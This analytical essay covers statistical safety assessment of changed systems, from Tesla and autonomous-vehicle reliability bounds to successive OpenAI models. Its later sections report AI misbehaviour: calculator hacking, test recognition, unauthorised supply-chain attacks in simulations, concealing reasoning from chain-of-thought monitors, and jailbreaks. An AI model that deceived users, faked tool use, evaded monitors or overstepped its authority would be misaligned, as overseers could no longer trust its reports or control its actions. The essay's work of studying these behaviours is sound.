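Keeping all the miles driven before a software change as evidence assumes that the change did no harm. In October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its "Full Self-Driving" test software, a driver-assistance system, to customers' cars in the United States. A communication fault between two chips caused false collision warnings and unnecessary sudden braking. Tesla withdrew the version within about a day and later recalled nearly 12,000 cars. Miles driven on the previous version could not have revealed the fault, because the update introduced it. Drivers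 noticed quickly because the false alarms were frequent. But a new fault that caused one death in 20 million miles would make a vehicle more than four times as dangerous as a human driver, and a small fleet could drive for months before anyone found it.

Discarding the operating record after every change wastes evidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, note that the standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Under that rule, a company with 275 million miles without a death would have no evidence left after correcting one line of code. They agree that a small change can greatly reduce reliability, but say that this is rare, so the old record becomes a little less relevant rather than irrelevant.

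Any answer between these two requires knowing which miles were driven with which version. Salako and Muhammad describe logs that record the software version and driving conditions for each decision a safety monitor makes, but they accept that such detailed logging may not always be practical.

### Combining the records from before and after

Salako and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to use both records. They define a situation as a particular system in a particular environment, and call the old situation A and the new one B. The same mathematics therefore applies whether the software or its surroundings change.

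In the vehicle example, a company has driven nA miles in City A without a death and wants to operate in City B, where it has driven nB miles without one. The required rate p is 10^-8 deaths per mile, roughly that of human drivers. The assessor states three beliefs. First, the rate in either city cannot be below 10^-15, because hardware can always fail. Second, in each city, the rate is at most an engineering goal g of 10^-10 with probability q = 0.9. Third, with probability c = 0.95, the rate in City B is no higher than in City A, which is a no-worse-than claim of the kind used earlier for a replaced protection system.

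Many joint priors for the two rates fit these beliefs. When c is greater than q, the worst one has only four points.

| Probability | Rate in City A | Rate in City B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 10^-10 | 10^-10 |
| 0.05 | 10^-15 | just above 10^-8 |
| 0.05 | just above 10^-8 | just above 10^-8 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 10^-10 |

The first point is the ordinary good case. At the second, the vehicle is almost perfect in City A but slightly too dangerous in City B, so its record in City A cannot reveal the problem. At the third, it is too dangerous in both cities. At the last, it is safe in City B but causes a death on every mile in City A. A single safe mile in City A rules out this last point, which removes 5% of the belief that the vehicle is safe in City B.

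Salako and colleagues prove that no prior consistent with the beliefs gives a lower confidence that City B meets the requirement. Apart from a factor so close to 1 that it makes no difference here, the result is G/(G + H + J), where

G = (c + q - 1) × e^(-g(nA + nB))

H = (1 - c) × e^(-p × nB)

J = (c - q) × e^(-p(nA + nB))

These are the weights of the first three points after both records. Old miles reduce J quickly but barely change H, which only miles in City B can reduce. The table applies the formula to the example, and its first row leaves out City A.

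| Miles in City A without a death | Confidence before any miles in City B | Miles needed in City B for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 90.0% | 75 million |
| 10 million | 89.9% | 76 million |
| 100 million | 92.5% | 44 million |
| 460 million | 94.1% | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 93.9% | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 86.2% | 112 million |

The old record is most useful at about 460 million miles, when it reduces the new driving needed by 58 million miles, or about one new mile for every eight old ones. Those 460 million miles would give 99.9% confidence that the vehicle meets the requirement in City A, but only 94.1% confidence that it does so in City B.

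The old record helps only if the assessor is more confident in the no-worse-than claim than in the vehicle meeting its goal. In this example, the exact value of c makes no difference if it is below 0.9. The worst-case confidence before any miles in City B is then at most 88.9%, and reaching 95% takes at least 87 million new miles, more than the company would need with no old record.

### Why a longer record can lower confidence

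The assessor is less confident after 10 billion safe miles than after 460 million because of the second point in the prior. A vehicle with a rate of 10^-10 has only a 37% chance of driving 10 billion miles without a death, while one with a rate of 10^-15 is almost certain to do so. Such a long record therefore suggests that the vehicle is almost perfect in City A, and under the worst prior, a vehicle that is almost perfect in City A is too dangerous in City B.

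Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject that belief because experience gives no reason to hold it, but nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. They suggest looking for another belief that the evidence supports, or for a mistake in the beliefs already stated. They also warn against choosing whichever form of belief gives the best result, which they call "an unethical and dangerous practice".

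Discarding the old miles can also make an assessment too optimistic. An assessor with these beliefs who ignored a record of 10 billion miles could report 90%, although the beliefs and the record together guarantee only 86%.

A year later, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, removed the problem with a stronger no-worse-than claim, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must believe, with probability c, that the new situation B is no worse than the old situation A, *whatever A's failure rate is*, so evidence that A is reliable can no longer reduce confidence in B.

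Two ways of replacing a system illustrate the difference. Suppose a company builds a new system from scratch, using methods that usually give better results. Records of past projects might show that, in 95% of random pairings, a system built with the newer methods is no worse than one built with the older methods. This supports only the weaker claim, because the old system might be unusually good for its kind. If engineers instead add an independent safety monitor to the old system, the new system should fail only where the old one would have, however good the old one was.

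With the stronger claim, the worst-case confidence rises steadily with the old record, but only up to a limit. For a very long old record it approaches

c × (1 - g)^nB / [c × (1 - g)^nB + (1 - c) × (1 - p)^nB]

Before the changed vehicle has driven any miles, this equals c. Even if the old evidence makes the assessor certain about the old vehicle, the doubt about the change remains.

By the formula, an unlimited old record in the example would raise the odds that the vehicle meets the requirement from 9:1 to 19:1. New miles alone would do the same after ln(19/9)/(p - g), or 75 million, so no old record can replace more new miles than that. If the assessor were 99% sure of the no-worse-than claim, the maximum would be 242 million. Better analysis of the change can therefore be worth more than any number of additional old miles.

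The advantage also shrinks as the new record grows. With c = 0.95, unlimited old evidence raises the confidence from 90% to 95% when there are no new miles, but only from 99.92% to 99.96% after 500 million new miles. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues solved only the case of unlimited old evidence, so their formula does not show how close an old record of realistic length comes to these gains.

Two later papers deal with systems whose design might be free of faults. In *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (2024), Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini estimate the chance that a changed system will complete a future period without failing. They combine a prior probability that the system has no faults, the records from before and after the change, and the confidence that the change did no harm. They again find that pre-change evidence can contribute substantially,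 especially while there is little experience after the change, but that its benefit has limits. *Impact of Prior Beliefs on Dependability Prediction for a Changed System* (2024), by the same researchers, examines how such predictions depend on the prior beliefs.

### The same software in new conditions

When only the conditions change, comparing how often difficult situations occur can support a no-worse-than claim. Salako and colleagues give the example of a deliberately stressful test, in which testers make the kinds of demand that the system handles worst more common than in real use, but keep the demands within each kind realistic. The overall failure probability should therefore be lower in real use than in the test. The claim fails if the testers misjudge which kinds are difficult, or if a defect in the test generator makes demands of one kind easier than real ones.

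*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the 2021 type of claim to a change of season. A vehicle drives in one city through autumn and winter, then continues with the same software in spring and summer. Adverse conditions, such as rain and poor visibility, make up 14% of its winter scenarios and 9% of its summer ones. The assessor is therefore 90% sure that summer is no worse.

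These percentages support the claim, but the figure of 90% does not follow from them, and the paper leaves a method for deriving it to future work. A season with fewer adverse scenarios is also not necessarily safer. Suppose the vehicle fails in 20 of every 10,000 adverse scenarios and one of every 10,000 others. Its winter failure probability is then about 3.7 × 10^-4. If summer brings more cyclists and the failure rate in other scenarios rises to three in 10,000, the summer failure probability is about 4.5 × 10^-4, even though adverse scenarios are less common.

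In the numerical example, the assessor is 80% sure, for each season, that the failure probability per scenario is at most 10^-4, while the requirement is 10^-3. The paper reports that after 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the worst-case confidence that the requirement is met is 0.844 with no winter scenarios and about 0.899 with 1,000. It concludes that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

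These figures do not follow from the stated beliefs. The following prior satisfies all of them.

| Probability | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10^-4 | 10^-4 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10^-4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | just above 10^-3 |

With no winter record, the first two rows give a probability of 0.8 that the vehicle meets the requirement in summer. A vehicle that meets it has a 98.0% chance of completing 200 summer scenarios without a failure, compared with 81.9% for one that just misses it. After 200 such scenarios without a failure, the posterior confidence is 0.784/(0.784 + 0.164), or 0.827. The stated beliefs allow this prior, so the worst case cannot be as high as 0.844.

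The figure for 1,000 winter scenarios is also too high. The four-point prior from the 2021 paper, which is consistent with the same beliefs, gives 0.847 instead of 0.899. Reaching 0.847 without a winter record would take about 363 summer scenarios, so by this calculation the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 163 summer ones, not 120.

The paper also says that the benefit levels off as the winter record grows, but under the stated beliefs, confidence peaks at about 0.858 near 2,200 winter scenarios and then declines. After 10,000, it is no more than 0.755, well below its value with no winter record. Confidence would level off, at about 0.915, if the improvement were assumed to be unconditional, but the paper states only the weaker belief. It omits the proof of its theorem, so the source of the discrepancy is unclear. A winter record can still replace some summer testing, but an assessor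 should not rely on the published numbers. The paper considers only fixed software and leaves updates to future work.

An assessor could also estimate a separate failure probability for each driving situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) does for machine-learning components. In principle, the assessor could then recalculate the overall risk for a new mix of situations without a no-worse-than claim, but each estimate would rest on only part of the record. If a vehicle completes 10,000 winter scenarios without a failure, the 95% bound on its winter failure probability is 3 × 10^-4. Splitting the record into 1,400 adverse and 8,600 other scenarios gives separate bounds of 2.1 × 10^-3 and 3.5 × 10^-4. Weighted for summer, these give an overall bound of about 5.1 × 10^-4, with a guaranteed confidence of only 90% because either bound could be wrong. This method also assumes the vehicle handles each kind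 of situation equally well in both seasons.

### Twenty updates in a row

The methods so far deal with a single change, but a vehicle may receive many, and the doubts about each add up, as they do over a series of replacement systems. Suppose the company is 99% sure, for each update, that it leaves the vehicle no worse. After 20 updates, it can guarantee only an 80% probability that none of them made the vehicle worse. If the chances of harm were independent, this would rise only to 82% (0.99^20). To guarantee 95% over 20 updates, the company would need to be 99.75% sure of each one.

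This accumulated doubt soon makes the oldest miles useless. In the City A example, the old record stops helping when confidence in the no-worse-than claim falls to 90%. With 99% confidence in each update, the guaranteed confidence falls to that level after ten updates. Miles from more recent versions could still help, because fewer updates separate them from the current version.

The guarantee may be too pessimistic about the latest version, since a later update can fix harm done by an earlier one. The company could compare the latest version directly with the first instead of relying on every update in between, but this gets harder as the versions become less alike.

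Some updates are also meant to improve a vehicle's performance rather than its safety and, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note, may not make it safer. If a company makes its vehicles less hesitant at junctions, for example, it may have no grounds for a no-worse-than claim. The researchers describe their results as a first step towards using experience from many changes, only some of which support such a claim.

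### Letting a small fleet justify a larger one

A company cannot collect hundreds of millions of miles before it deploys any vehicles, so it starts with a few and adds more if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how quickly it can expand through this process, which they call confidence bootstrapping. At each stage, the company only needs enough confidence that the fleet will get through the next period without a mishap, such as a serious accident caused by its self-driving functions.

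The calculation uses Strigini and Povyakalo's earlier result on software that may contain no faults. The assessor states a prior probability that the software has no faults and chooses a required confidence. The method gives a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation for which that confidence holds in the worst case. The horizon is a fixed multiple of the operation completed so far. The table shows the prior probability needed for different multiples.

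| Horizon as a multiple of past operation | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With a prior of 0.92, two months without a mishap therefore give 95% confidence that the next ten will also be free of mishaps, if the fleet stays the same size. If a mine plans to use a fixed set of self-driving trucks for 30 years, five years without a mishap give the same confidence in the remaining 25.

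A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner than a fleet of constant size. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. If the horizon is five times the past operation, the fleet reaches it when total operation is six times the present amount, which happens when the fleet is √6, or about 2.45, times its present age. One year without a mishap therefore covers only about another year and a half.

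In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The pilot provides 120 vehicle-months of operation, which gives a horizon of 600 vehicle-months. The original five vehicles would take ten years to reach it, but the growing fleet does so in about ten months. If the company adds only three vehicles a month for the first year and then ten, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. A company can use this calculation to slow its expansion whenever the horizon becomes too short.

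These long horizons are most plausible for vehicles doing simple work in places such as mines and factories, where a simple safety monitor might have a high probability of being fault-free. Vehicles on public roads have complex control software that relies on machine learning, so for them Bishop and colleagues replace the belief in fault-freeness with a belief that the mishap rate is very low. In their example, the assessor is 80% sure that the rate is at most 10^-8 per kilometre and wants 90% confidence in each stage. The horizon is then about three times the past operation. After one test vehicle has driven for a month without a mishap, the fleet can grow to three vehicles in the second month and, if there are still no mishaps, nine in the third. After that third month, the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months, which justify another 39, or just over four months for nine vehicles.

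This approximation works only for early tests. If each vehicle drives 10,000 km a month, 100 vehicle-months is a million kilometres. A rate of 10^-8 per kilometre would give a 1% chance of a mishap over that distance, which is small compared with the 10% risk the assessor accepts. For a fleet that drives 100 million kilometres, the same rate would make a mishap more likely than not.

The method allows a stated risk at every stage, 5% or 10% in these examples. With a prior probability of 0.92 that the software is fault-free, the total risk over the life of the fleet cannot exceed 8%, because fault-free software never causes a mishap. But the full 8% may be present on the first day, because there is no operating record yet and faulty software could fail almost at once. The first step therefore does not meet the 5% limit, and the company has to justify it by other means, such as simulation and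 closed-track tests. Starting with few vehicles at least limits the number of accidents that can happen before the company stops.

The prior also needs good evidence. Bishop and colleagues note that the early Space Shuttle software was expensive to develop, yet had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

As with any claim of fault-freeness, a single mishap ends the process. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on. If the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident within the first 100,000 is a strong warning. Later, stopping after one accident is too severe, since even a vehicle that meets the target will eventually have one. They had not yet extended the method to fleets that have had a few mishaps.

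Bishop and colleagues also warn that a summer record should not be used to predict winter driving, and that one test vehicle cannot cover all the regions where a fleet will operate. For vehicles on public roads, the basic calculation applies only between one software update and the next. Miles driven before an update can still count if the company shows convincingly that the update did not reduce safety, though the result will be somewhat pessimistic. If some doubt about the update remains, the company would have to combine bootstrapping with the no-worse-than methods, and Bishop and colleagues left that combination to future research.

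## AI models replaced every few months

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, change more thoroughly than vehicle software. They are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it, and a developer may replace one within months. They also get far more use than any test fleet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of queries to deployed models at billions a day.

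Researchers have begun to apply reliability theory to these models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without a failure, if the tasks are independent draws from an operational profile. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also treats each response as an independent trial. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that any reliability figure holds only for particular users and conditions of use.

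Zhao cites the work on replaced protection systems but does not apply it to a new AI model. The estimates below of how strongly an old model's record counts as evidence about its successor therefore extend the reactor and vehicle results and are not published findings.

### Four models in about six months

OpenAI had GPT-5.4 in public use by March 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an evaluation of GPT-5.5 by early May. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026).

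A new release usually has new weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. For Zhao, the software under assessment also includes the developer's standing instructions to the model, the documents it can look up and the filters around it. Some of these can change while the model keeps its name. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. They note that OpenAI had updated the instructions in the meantime, which may explain some of the variation.

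Users' tasks change as well. Zhao cites a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers about 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. If a better model attracts harder work, its users may see more failures than before.

Engineers who retrain a model also lose one of the best arguments that a change did no harm, which is that they only added a part, such as a monitor, and left the rest alone. Training adjusts weights that the model uses for many different tasks, so training meant to improve its programming could alter its medical advice. Engineers can't rule this out by reading the weights as they might read a few changed lines of code. For Astra, OpenAI describes changes to both the mix of data in the first stage of training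 and the grading of the model's answers in a later stage. Adding a filter in front of an unchanged model is still a local change, so engineers can make a stronger claim that it did no harm.

### A billion uses, and failures that nobody notices

Many kinds of misbehaviour are common enough for a developer to estimate their rates directly. For example, in about 35 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. The zero-failure bound matters for rarer and more serious failures, such as giving someone usable instructions for a chemical weapon.

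For these, the number of uses is seldom the problem. Suppose that each use fails with probability p, and that somebody notices each failure with probability d, independently of the others. A record of n uses with no noticed failure then limits dp rather than p, so the 95% bound on p is

3/(dn)

After a billion uses with no noticed failure, the bound on the failure rate is 3 × 10^-9 if people notice every failure, but 3 × 10^-7 if they notice only 1%. At a failure rate of 3 × 10^-7, a billion uses would contain about 300 failures on average, and people would notice about three of them. Raising the share of failures people notice from 1% to 10% would improve the bound as much as collecting another nine billion uses.

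If a developer relies on checking a random sample, d can't exceed the share of uses in the sample. A perfect check of 200,000 messages out of a billion gives a d of 0.0002 and a bound of 1.5 × 10^-5, the same bound as if only those 200,000 messages had been sent.

The value of d is hard to know. A developer could plant known failures among ordinary conversations and count how many the reviewers find, but this would measure detection only for failures like the planted ones. Zhao cites an experiment in which people overlooked some of the models' wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. If nobody notices a certain kind of failure, its d is zero, and no amount of use without reported failures can put an upper bound on how often it happens.

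A billion uses are also not a billion independent trials, because replies within one conversation depend on what came before. The problem is worse for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, because each action changes the conditions for the next.

### Hostile users and recognisable tests

The bound assumes a stable operational profile. Zhao warns that attackers choose their inputs in response to a model's defences, so the risk they pose need not follow the pattern of past use. Suppose one wording always defeats a model's safeguards, but turns up by chance only once in ten billion uses. A record of a billion uses would probably not include it. If someone publishes the wording and it then appears in one use in a million, the probability of failure from this cause rises ten-thousandfold, even though the model has not changed.

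Test results are also limited as evidence because a model may be able to tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked where each came from. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, and 5.4% of those from real conversations. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, but OpenAI accepts that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended.

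If a model can detect that it is being tested, then in reliability terms the test is an input that never occurs in service, like the special signal that put Ladkin's example software into maintenance mode. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would pass every test it detected, so more testing of the same kind could not reveal the problem, as with the perfectly correlated miles in Salako and Zhao's model.

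### Forecasts from near misses

A classical test treats a query that almost produced a dangerous answer the same as one that never could. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query 999 times and give a dangerous answer on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, take this into account by measuring each query's chance of producing a dangerous answer, which they call its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many replies to the same query, or calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.

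They then ask how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They convert each probability p into a score, -ln(-ln p), and take the ten highest scores in a test set. For each of these, they plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high against the score itself. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line, which they extend to larger numbers of queries.

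Suppose failure probabilities start at 10^-6 in the riskiest 1% of queries and at 10^-4 in the riskiest 0.1%. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then cause a failure about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test that took one reply to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures.

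Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

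On a logarithmic scale, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by an average factor of more than 2,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that even these errors were small in absolute terms, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

In a more realistic trial, they sampled whole replies from the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 on the questions where no instruction in the test set had yet made the bad answer the more likely one, which are the cases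 where a developer would need a forecast.

Jones and colleagues have not shown that their method works for a billion uses. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires a factor of a million. They expect the line to continue, but they fit it to only ten points and have not yet given a margin of uncertainty. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which excludes attackers who adapt.

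The forecast's main advantage for a model that will soon be replaced is that it needs little data, so a developer can repeat it for each release instead of arguing that the old model's record still applies.

### How sure can anyone be that the new model is no worse?

Williams and colleagues reuse part of the old record differently. They take the openings of real conversations with the old model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the misbehaviour. The old record supplies the operational profile, and the replies are fresh evidence about the new model. Using real openings also makes the test harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

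For GPT-5.4, researchers used a simulation to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the rates in real use. They compared these forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds, but overall it was not significantly more accurate. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for a different set of 11 kinds, and the simulation had the smaller error for eight of those. Carrying over the old figures therefore works well when little has changed, but an assessor can't know in advance whether that is the case.

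The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Users' conversations apparently changed little between the two models, although the study left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

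These results give a rough idea of c, the probability that a new system is no worse than the old one. Over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 84% of cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time when they replaced OpenAI's private conversations with older public ones, as an outside assessor would have to. Both figures are too low for the vehicle example, where the old record helped only if c was greater than the assessor's 90% confidence that the system met its goal. They are only loosely comparable with c, since they cover fairly common misbehaviour and mix rises with falls.

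Direct comparisons of successive models are another reason for caution. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. In simulated coding work for OpenAI's own staff, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

Astra looks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in most of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI found it more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) and better at staying within its authority. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. However, AISI reported on 28 September that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The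 Next Web, AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The tasks and safeguards differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a claim that a new model is "no worse" has to refer to one kind of failure under stated conditions.

The count of flags also depends on d, the probability that monitors catch misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. If monitors caught Astra's misbehaviour half as often as Sol's, half as many flags would mean that Astra misbehaved as often as Sol. There is no evidence that detection fell that far, and most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. But comparing two models still requires an estimate of d for each.

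An assessor could defend a high c for a filter added to an unchanged model, or for a particular attack that both models have faced in identical tests. But these comparisons don't support using the 95% from the vehicle example when the model has been retrained and all kinds of failure are considered together.

Even a c of 95% would save little testing once the model was in service. Suppose the requirement is one failure in a million uses, the goal is one in ten million, and the assessor starts out 90% sure that the new model meets the goal. By the vehicle formula, adjusted for detection, however long the old model's record, it could replace at most 830,000 uses of the new model if people notice every failure, or 83 million if they notice 1% of failures. A service with a billion uses a day would collect 83 million in two hours, although reviewers might take much longer to find the failures.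 If the requirement and goal were ten thousand times stricter, the service would need more than two years to collect ten thousand times as many uses, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

### Evidence with an expiry date

A safety case, as AISI uses the term, sets out the reasons for believing an AI system is safe to train or deploy in a particular setting. A new model changes the system, and often the setting too, so someone has to decide which parts of the argument still hold.

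The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows a form of no-worse-than argument. Developers who sign it normally need independent outside evaluations, but according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can claim an exemption by showing that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The comparison uses benchmark scores and similarities such as architecture. That may be reasonable for common failures, but a benchmark of a few thousand questions can't show that two models are similarly likely to fail in a way that happens once in a million uses.

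Zhao proposes a record that expires. It would state the users, the version of the service, what counts as a failure, how assessors detect one, the review date, and which changes require an earlier review. Light monitoring would continue between full rounds of testing, so that not every release would need a full round.

Zhao's example is a customer-support model that must be shown, with 95% confidence, to fail seriously in fewer than 2.5% of conversations about disputed bills. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance. At the same observed rate, about 1,500 independent conversations would bring the bound just below 2.5%. A company could repeat a test of that size for each release, but not the larger tests needed for very rare failures. Zhao presents the scheme as a research agenda, and nobody has yet validated it as a whole.

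He would also record the version of the scoring method, since a new rubric or judge can change the measured reliability of an unchanged model. For example, on 22 September, less than three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected some of its published results on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used its earlier work mainly as a source of tests. It tested the new model against jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing, then searched for new ones with its latest automated attackers. It also required an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use the model. For outside users, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Such monitoring can raise d in situations where a failure could directly damage other systems.
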